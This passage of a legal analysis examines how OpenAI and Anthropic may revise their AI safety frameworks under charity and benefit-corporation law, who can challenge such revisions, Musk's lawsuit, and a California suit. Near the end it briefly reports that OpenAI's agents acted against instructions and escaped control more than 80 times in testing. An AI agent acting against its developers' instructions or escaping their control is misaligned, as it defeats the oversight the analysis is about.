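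That argument should fail because of the word "including" in the memorandum. Committee decisions are examples of safety issues, and a threshold for biological weapons is a safety issue whether or not anyone shows it to the committee. The purpose of the deal also supports a broad reading. The Delaware Department of Justice said its attorney general wanted to prevent the company's financial interests from diluting the "public safety mission", and a narrow reading would allow that.

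The boundary is less clear for risks that a company can describe as matters of product policy. When OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, it relied partly on its terms of service to deal with political manipulation. If it did the same today, it could say that rules about election campaigns were product policy. A critic could reply that OpenAI had once treated extreme persuasion as a catastrophic risk. Both descriptions are plausible, and a court might apply the mission-only rule to a model that could manipulate almost anyone but not to a ban on campaign leaflets.

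Some decisions affect safety without being about it. The testing team's budget, a product's launch date and the price of computing power all influence how carefully a company tests its models. If the rule covered every decision with some effect on safety, directors could hardly consider stockholders, and the attorneys general did not restore OpenAI's earlier general duty. In 2025, Not for Private Gain criticised the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. Revising the framework is much more clearly a safety decision than any of these, so uncertainty about borderline cases shouldn't excuse loosening a threshold.

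### When money is a reason based on the mission

The more serious difficulty is that directors can cite the mission as a reason to seek commercial strength. OpenAI says its mission and its commercial success advance together, and its lawyers made much the same argument to California. On that view, a director who wants more revenue isn't considering stockholders, and their profit is incidental.

The certificate can't sensibly forbid this kind of reasoning altogether, because even directors loyal only to the mission would want to know if a revision would bankrupt the company within a month. But if every such argument were accepted, the rule would have no effect, since nearly anything that helps a company's finances also helps it compete.

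Directors can make the argument more credible by explaining how the money would serve the mission. Suppose a looser threshold would bring in an extra $2 billion, and the directors say the money will pay for better safeguards. If they budget an extra $20 million for safeguards, they have accounted for 1% of the extra revenue. They could say the other 99% keeps OpenAI at the frontier, where it can influence how the technology develops. Then they should explain what that influence would achieve to justify the extra danger, because stockholders would also want OpenAI to stay at the frontier.

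The rule is therefore most useful against boards that keep careless records. An email saying that a threshold must be removed before the quarterly results would be hard to defend. A well-advised board could make the same decision and cite only the benefit to humanity in its records. The rule can't ensure that the stated reason is sincere, but it would still require the directors to give one that outsiders could later test against what happened.

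An initial public offering would increase the pressure on the directors. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. New investors would follow the share price daily, and the directors would have to disregard it whenever they discussed a threshold.

### What it would take to remove the rule

According to Not for Private Gain's 2025 analysis, the mission-only rule is in Article III of OpenAI Group's certificate. The California memorandum requires the Foundation's written approval for any amendment to that article, in addition to the votes of the company's directors and stockholders. If all shares carried equal votes, the Foundation and Microsoft together could have formed a stockholder majority when the restructuring closed. The other stockholders couldn't have changed the article without the Foundation, even if they had all agreed.

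The 21-day notice to the attorneys general is less reliable here because it covers "any change to the PBC mission", and a rule about what directors may consider isn't obviously part of the mission. OpenAI could argue that deleting the rule leaves the mission unchanged and so requires no advance notice.

The deletion still wouldn't be safe, because the attorney general agreed to the restructuring on the understanding that the certificate would contain this rule, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. He could argue that deleting the rule broke the agreement. But he might first learn of the deletion from the filed certificate, and it would be better for him to hear three weeks before the Foundation agreed to it. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported no known amendments to the certificate since the restructuring.

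### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic has no rule that excludes stockholders' interests from safety decisions, so its directors may weigh the cost of a safeguard against its benefit to the public, as in any other PBC. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the company warns investors in its share filing that it may delay or give up business opportunities for the sake of its public benefit. That warning allows the directors to be cautious but does not require them to be.

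Under the approval rule in Anthropic's earlier policies, version 3.0 would have needed the board's approval, and the board would have had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust first. Anthropic does not seem to have published the board's vote or the trustees' advice. Because the rule didn't require the trustees' consent, the directors could have gone ahead even if every trustee had objected.

The trust influences the policy by choosing three of the seven directors and nominating another. At a full meeting, a revision needs four votes, so the three directors elected by the other stockholders need the vote of at least one director the trust chose or nominated. If the trust's nominee votes with them, the revision passes even if the three directors the trust chose oppose it.

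The trustees can't tell any of these directors how to vote. NDTV Profit notes that the trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive either. If the three directors it elects approve a revision it dislikes, the trust can replace them, but by then the new policy is in force. Mowshowitz reads the filing as describing a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That criticism seems fair about policy revisions, since the trustees have to work through directors who also have a business to run.

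Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. As directors of the company, they have the same duty to balance interests as the rest of its board, whereas the members of OpenAI's committee serve a charity.

### Amending Anthropic's certificate

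An amendment to Anthropic's public benefit would have to start with the board, so the trust's choice of directors matters. The stockholders would then vote, and the trust generally has no say in that vote. If an amendment counts as a general matter, the founders' 50.1% of the vote would be enough to meet Delaware's default requirement.

Under the old two-thirds rule, they would have needed another 16 or 17 percentage points of support. The model act would go much further, because each of Anthropic's five share classes would vote separately. The trust's one share would count as a whole class, so the trust could veto the change.

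Delaware gives a class of stock its own vote on an amendment that would harm that class's special rights. The trust would probably get such a vote on an amendment that cut the number of directors it elects, but not on one that reworded the public benefit, because that would leave the trust's rights unchanged. A developer that wanted to make its public benefit harder to change could write its certificate to require a larger vote or someone else's consent.

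KSL reports that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if somebody outside the mission obtained the trust's share. This protects the public benefit against a change of owner, but the usual vote could still amend it.

When most of the founders have left and their special share lapses, public investors will have much more say in an amendment, but the trust will still be able to elect a majority of the board. An amendment would then need support from both directors the trust had chosen and investors who bought shares to make money. It might be harder to pass than it is now, when one group can supply the whole stockholder majority.

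### The five procedures compared

The table shows what each organisation must do to change the purpose or public benefit in its certificate. The voting requirements are defaults, which a certificate can make stricter.

| | Delaware nonprofit | California nonprofit | Delaware benefit corporation | OpenAI Group | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Directors | Directors, and any voting members | Directors and stockholders | Directors, stockholders and the OpenAI Foundation | Directors and stockholders |
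| Vote | Majority of the whole board | Board vote, plus any members' vote | Board vote, then a majority of voting stock | The same, plus the Foundation's written approval | The same; founders have 50.1% on general matters |
| Outside notice | None under the amendment statute | None for most amendments; the charity may ask for a ruling | None to an attorney general | 21 days to both attorneys general before the Foundation consents | None to an attorney general; investors get securities disclosures |
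| Court approval | Not for the amendment, but perhaps for using old assets | Not for the amendment, but probably for using old assets | No | No | No |
| Existing assets | May stay with the old purpose | Probably stay with the old purpose | Move to the new benefit | The company's move; the Foundation's shares stay charitable | Move to the new benefit |

A safety framework isn't part of the certificate at any of these organisations, so none of these steps applies when directors revise one.

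### One revision under five sets of rules

Suppose the directors of each organisation want to limit a firm promise to stop training dangerous models, so that it applies only when no competitor is close behind. The reasons they give in their papers are that a rival will release such a model within six weeks whatever they do, and that stopping would cost $400 million in sales.

At the Delaware nonprofit, the directors can adopt the new wording at an ordinary meeting. They don't have to notify anyone or go to court, and the charity's assets stay dedicated to the same purpose. The rival's plans are a respectable reason for the change, but the directors have to explain how the lost sales affect the charitable purpose, perhaps by showing what work the money would have paid for. A critic would have to show that the new wording poses a palpable threat to that purpose, which would depend on how dangerous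 the models were and what other safeguards remained.

The California nonprofit can make the change just as easily. Its directors can't use the procedure for asking the attorney general to rule on an amendment in advance, since they aren't amending anything. If the attorney general has doubts, he can demand their papers and ask whether the charity is still carrying out its purpose. The court in *Holt* looked at a college's work as a whole, so the charity's remaining safety practices would matter a great deal.

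For an ordinary benefit corporation, the $400 million is a legitimate reason in itself. Its directors must weigh the stockholders' financial interests, and they can say openly that the sales were the deciding factor. The Delaware Code protects their decision if they are informed and disinterested, unless no person of "ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself disqualify a director, whereas in *Oberly* share ownership was enough to make two of a charity's directors interested in a sale. If the old promise was one of the board's standards, the company may have to mention the change in its next statement to stockholders, which could be two years away.

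The directors of OpenAI Group would have to exclude the lost sales from their reasoning. They could still rely on the rival's release, because it affects whether a pause would help humanity. If they deleted the sentence about sales from their papers and approved the same wording the next morning, a judge might suspect that lost sales had still influenced their decision. They would be safer if they considered the mission afresh, asked whether a shorter pause or stronger safeguards would do more good, and recorded the answer.

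The Safety and Security Committee would probably have the right to block the revision, although the contract that would settle this isn't public. The attorneys general wouldn't receive notice unless the change also reduced the committee's authority. OpenAI might not have to publish a justification either, because its Frontier Governance Framework has no commitment to stop development, as Not For Private Gain points out.

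Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026, when it dropped its firm commitment to pause if it lacks a significant lead. Its directors could consider the competitor and the $400 million together, and under its earlier approval rule they would need the trust's advice but not its consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the share filing that Anthropic won't slow the pace of development on its own and wants the whole industry to act together. The new promise, which depends on what rivals do, fits that position much better than the old one.

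The procedures would differ much more if the promise to stop had been in the certificate. The Delaware nonprofit's board could remove it by a majority vote of all its directors, but money the charity had raised under the promise might stay subject to it. The benefit corporation would need its stockholders' approval to remove it, but the promise would then no longer bind any of its money. OpenAI Group would also need the Foundation's written approval if the promise was in Article III, and the 21 days' notice would apply if the promise was part of the mission itself.

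## Who can contest a revision, and what a court could order

Limits on what directors may do with a safety framework matter only if someone can ask a judge to enforce them. Most people at risk from a weaker framework can't bring such a case, and the obstacles differ widely among those who can.

| Challenger | Ground for suing | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attorney general | The charity departed from its purpose or misused its assets | May have other priorities, or have approved the arrangement |
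| Director of the charity | The other directors breached the charitable trust | Should sue while still in office |
| Donor or founder | The charity broke a term of the gift | Must prove that the gift had terms |
| Stockholder of a benefit corporation | The directors failed to balance the interests they must weigh | Must own enough stock |
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group broke its certificate or its contract with the Foundation | Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board |
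| Member of the public | Usually none | Can only petition the attorney general |

### Attorneys general and dissenting directors

An attorney general doesn't have to show that a revision harmed him, and he can demand a charity's papers before deciding whether to sue. California's Government Code generally allows him ten years to bring a case over a charitable trust. But he may decline to sue for reasons unrelated to the merits, such as a shortage of lawyers or an agreement his office has already signed.

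In *Holt*, the attorney general declined to act, and the Supreme Court of California let the three dissenting trustees sue anyway. It reasoned that an attorney general may not hear about misconduct, and may not understand its effects as well as the people responsible for running the charity. California's Corporations Code now lists directors among those who may sue over a breach of charitable trust.

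A dissenting director would be well placed to challenge a revised framework because she would have seen the board papers and heard the other directors' reasons. She would be safer suing before she resigns. In *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered a self-dealing claim by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, and Shivon Zilis, a former employee. The California statute allows such claims by current directors, officers and members, and the judge ruled that past membership was not enough. She applied California's rules although OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, but a Delaware court might start from its own law.

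### Donors

In the same order, the judge accepted for the purposes of the motion that Musk could sue over a charitable trust as a donor. The law is divided on this. The American Law Institute's older summary of trust law does not let donors sue, but its newer one does. The judge followed what she called the modern trend. In January 2026 she also rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk had lost standing by giving through an intermediary, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

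A donor with standing still has to prove that the gift had terms. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued at the trial that Musk gave his money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026). Someone contesting a revised framework on this ground would need to show that a gift was conditional on the framework, or at least on some safety commitment. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, so its early donors could not have made that document a condition of their gifts.

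### Why members of the public usually can't sue

People who benefit from a charity can sometimes sue if they belong to a small, clearly defined group. In *Alco Gravure*, the New York Court of Appeals allowed employees to sue because the printers' foundation existed for them and their families. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. If all of them could sue, OpenAI might face conflicting lawsuits over each release, with some people claiming it was reckless and others that it came too slowly.

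Limiting who can sue also protects charities from opponents with interests of their own. Musk, who owns the competing AI company xAI, led an offer of about $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets in February 2025, while he was asking the judge to block its conversion. The judge wrote that the offer undermined his claim of irreparable harm. His motives don't show that his legal argument was wrong, but letting anyone sue would give competitors an easy way to slow down a charity.

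The drawback of the restriction is that one official decides whether anyone represents the public. A private person can ask California's attorney general for "relator" status, which is permission to bring the case with his approval. Musk and Zilis asked, but he had not answered by March 2025. Others have petitioned him to act himself, which he can decline to do. In May 2026 a coalition asked him to revisit his agreement with OpenAI, and Economic Security Project quoted one of its members, Teri Olle, as saying that he needed to "step in".

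A benefit corporation is no easier for outsiders to challenge. Under Delaware's statute, the directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit.

### Stockholders and the OpenAI Foundation

Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders who want to enforce a benefit corporation's balancing duty must own at least 2% of its outstanding shares, alone or together. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

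The exchange rule greatly reduces the stake a shareholder needs to sue a large developer. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion in May 2026, so 2% would have been worth about $17 billion if all shares had equal value. If OpenAI Group listed its shares, the required stake would fall to $2 million. At Anthropic, which has already listed, that was about 18,000 shares at the opening price of $111.50, which a wealthy critic of the company could afford.

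Winning would be much harder than qualifying to sue, because Delaware law protects most informed, disinterested decisions about that balance. Many stockholders would gain from a looser framework, so the most likely plaintiff might be an investor who thinks a catastrophe would ruin the company, or one who bought the stock to sue.

OpenAI Group also has a rule that its directors may consider only the mission on safety issues. A stockholder enforcing that rule could argue that section 367 doesn't apply, because the claim isn't about balancing. The company could reply that the rule only adjusts the balancing duty for one kind of decision. Even if the stockholder is right, anyone suing on the company's behalf must ordinarily have owned stock when the directors acted, and must first ask the board to sue or show why asking would be pointless.

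The OpenAI Foundation has more than enough stock to sue, but it doesn't need to, because it can replace the company's directors or, on a natural reading of its contract, refuse to approve a looser framework. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation would keep these powers after a stock market listing.

The Foundation may be unwilling to use them. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes OpenAI as a profit-seeking enterprise "with a charitable shareholder". Nine directors sit on both boards, so if the Foundation sued, most of its board would be challenging decisions they had made, or failed to reverse, at the company. But if those directors let a dangerous revision stand, they could be breaching their duty to the charity, and the attorney general could sue them for that breach.

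### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in August 2024, and by November he had 26 claims against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman, Microsoft and others. His central claim was that his donations had created a charitable trust, which OpenAI breached by becoming a business.

In March 2025, the judge in Musk's lawsuit refused to block OpenAI's planned conversion. Musk had no gift agreement, so he relied on emails. In one from 2017, he refused to keep funding OpenAI without a firm commitment to stay a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The judge thought the emails highly suggestive but called Musk's chance of proving a trust a "toss-up". She offered him an early trial.

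In January 2026 the judge let the charitable trust claim go to trial. By then Musk was claiming that he had attached two terms to his gifts: OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. Neither term concerned safety, although he had raised it when he asked her to block the conversion. OpenAI (2026) later quoted his brief as accusing it of "abandoning its mission as a safety-first charitable organization".

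Three weeks before the trial, Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, asked for a permanent injunction requiring OpenAI to honour its founding commitments, including "safety-first AI development". He also asked the judge to unwind the restructuring, remove Altman from the charity's board, and order the return of all improper gains to the charity. OpenAI called this a "legal ambush". It pointed out that in his January notice Musk had sought more than $100 billion from the charity for himself, and that the judge had already ruled that he couldn't seek money on the charity's behalf.

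After a three-week trial, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment "as untimely" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors did not have to decide whether Microsoft aided a breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him.

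Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. In July, IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) described a different Ninth Circuit appeal, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. SFist (2026) reported after the verdict that an antitrust part of Musk's case was still unresolved, and a federal appeal usually has to wait until the trial judge has dealt with every claim.

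### What the rulings say about policy and purpose

Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose, so the case has no holding on when a policy change becomes a change of purpose. The dispute was also about corporate form and money, so even a complete victory for Musk on his two terms would not have established that a testing threshold was part of the purpose.

The judge came closest to addressing this question in March 2025, when she looked to the certificate of incorporation to decide whether an injunction would serve the public. That supports starting with the purpose clause. However, she quoted the 2015 wording, which OpenAI had since amended, and her preliminary ruling doesn't bind a state court. Daniel Hemel and John Coates, two law professors who testified at the trial, saw no problem with OpenAI's for-profit arm, partly because of the value it had created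 for the charity. That value is relevant to whether OpenAI gave its assets away, but it wouldn't justify dropping a safeguard.

The ruling on timing may matter more to future challengers. Musk had three years to bring his charitable trust claim, so harm before August 2021 was too old to support it. The Daily Journal reported that OpenAI dated the alleged breach to 2019, when it created the for-profit arm, while Musk said the breach wasn't complete, or that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the cap on profits.

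A critic of a framework that OpenAI had loosened in stages would face the same difficulty. If she sued after the first loosening, OpenAI would say that one small revision couldn't change its purpose, but if she waited for the fifth, it might say that she had known about the problem for years. If the three-year limit applied to the April 2025 revision and began when OpenAI published it, a donor would have until April 2028 to sue. She could argue that each revision was a new breach, or that only the combined effect was one, but Musk's loss shows that waiting is risky. The attorney general has longer to sue, so he is better suited to bring a case about gradual change.

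### California's suit of November 2026

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026. The caption of his complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute rather than charity law, which he also enforces and could have sued under.

The unfair competition claim is partly about honesty. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure conditions, when it had "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He doesn't name the policies in that paragraph, but the Preparedness Framework would be an obvious candidate, and it applies to models that OpenAI uses internally. The nuisance claim is about danger. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public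 Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards since the attack on Hugging Face and had created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. No court has ruled on the allegations.

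Neither claim depends on OpenAI's charitable status. Bonta could sue an ordinary company for misleading the public or endangering it. He wouldn't have to show what "benefits all of humanity" requires, or answer the argument that a court should defer to directors who acted in good faith. A charity claim would have been harder to prove, and more awkward for him because he had agreed a year earlier not to oppose OpenAI's new structure. Those are reasons enough to leave it out, even if he thinks it is sound.

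Bonta has endorsed the basic idea behind such a claim. In September 2025, he and Delaware's attorney general wrote to OpenAI's board after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT. They said that ensuring safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, according to MLex (2025). They did not have to prove a case to send that letter. Bonta's choice of claims in 2026 is weak evidence that he saw an easier way to win, and little evidence of whether the charity theory would succeed. He could still try it later.

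Of the three claims, only the one under charity law concerns whether the organisation was entitled to weaken its framework at all. A claim about misleading statements depends on a gap between what a developer promises and what it does. If OpenAI openly deleted a safeguard and then followed the weaker framework, it would have closed that gap, and the claim would lose much of its force. The nuisance claim would remain if the danger was serious enough.

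### Orders about procedure

A declaration is the mildest order a court could make. It states the parties' legal positions without commanding anyone to act. A judge might declare that a revision needed the approval of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, or that it exceeded the directors' powers. OpenAI would probably comply, since ignoring the declaration would make an injunction more likely.

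A court could issue an injunction setting the revision aside until the directors adopt it properly. If the directors had rushed the vote by email, as the invented charity's did, the judge could restore the old rule and make them decide again, with their staff's memo in front of them and without the director who owned shares. They might approve the same wording a month later, but the order would still have delayed any release that depended on it.

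The attorney general could also enforce the California memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court, where his suit is pending. If OpenAI reduced the committee's authority without the promised notice, he could ask the court to restore that authority until OpenAI gave notice. He couldn't use the memorandum to restore a particular threshold, because it contains no thresholds.

### Removing directors and recovering money

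A court can remove a charity's directors for serious misconduct, but this would be a drastic response to one revision. In its reply to Musk, OpenAI argued that under California's removal statute, only a director, enough of the charity's members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove directors. It noted that California's attorney general had brought both cases Musk cited. It is uncertain whether the statute applies to a Delaware charity, and OpenAI didn't need to settle that to make its argument.

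Removing directors makes more sense if they hid evidence or defied an earlier order. If they made an honest mistake about a threshold, replacing them might deprive the charity of experience without improving its policy. The judge could instead appoint someone to monitor their decisions. Musk's lawyers cited the J. Paul Getty Trust, an arts charity where an independent overseer monitored operations after its head committed financial misconduct.

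Money is a poor remedy for a weakened safeguard. In his suit, Bonta asks the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and to make each defendant pay $2,500 per violation. OpenAI says it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 incidents counted as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the judge counted misled users instead.

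A large penalty against the Foundation would come out of assets already dedicated to the public. Musk's original plan to have the charity pay him had the same problem. His later plan to return gains to the charity fits charity law better, although it's hard to calculate how much extra money a company earned by dropping one safety test.

### Whether a court could order a board to keep a threshold

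Musk's proposed injunction would have gone further than any of these orders. He wanted the judge to keep authority over every future product release that affected OpenAI's founding commitments and to punish violations as contempt of court. OpenAI objected that a court would have to "police future business decisions as they arise" indefinitely and would displace the attorneys general who already supervise the charity. The verdict came during a hearing on remedies, so the judge never had to rule on the proposal.

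OpenAI's objection is convincing against an order as vague as "safety-first AI development", because nobody could tell in advance whether releasing a particular model would be contempt. It is less convincing against an order to keep one specific rule, such as not releasing a model above a stated threshold for biological weapons until outside experts have tested its safeguards. A judge could check whether OpenAI had obeyed such an order.

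It is harder to justify choosing that threshold over another. The purpose clause doesn't contain one, and a judge who chose one would be managing the charity in the directors' place. She would also have no good way of knowing when the science had changed. In an ordinary case, she should therefore correct how the directors made their decision and leave the choice of threshold to them.

A judge would have firmer grounds to enforce a threshold if it was in the certificate, a gift agreement or a contract, because the developer would have made that commitment binding. She might also order the directors to keep a safeguard if removing it clearly threatened the charitable purpose and they had no replacement. Even then, she could let them substitute an equally effective protection. A developer could also agree to a fixed threshold in a settlement, which a judge could make enforceable without having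 to decide that the purpose clause required the threshold.

If Bonta proves in California's nuisance claim that OpenAI's testing endangers the public, the judge could order particular safeguards to stop the danger. She could do the same to a company with no charitable purpose. OpenAI could ask her to change the order when a test became obsolete, but its board could no longer drop the safeguard on its own.
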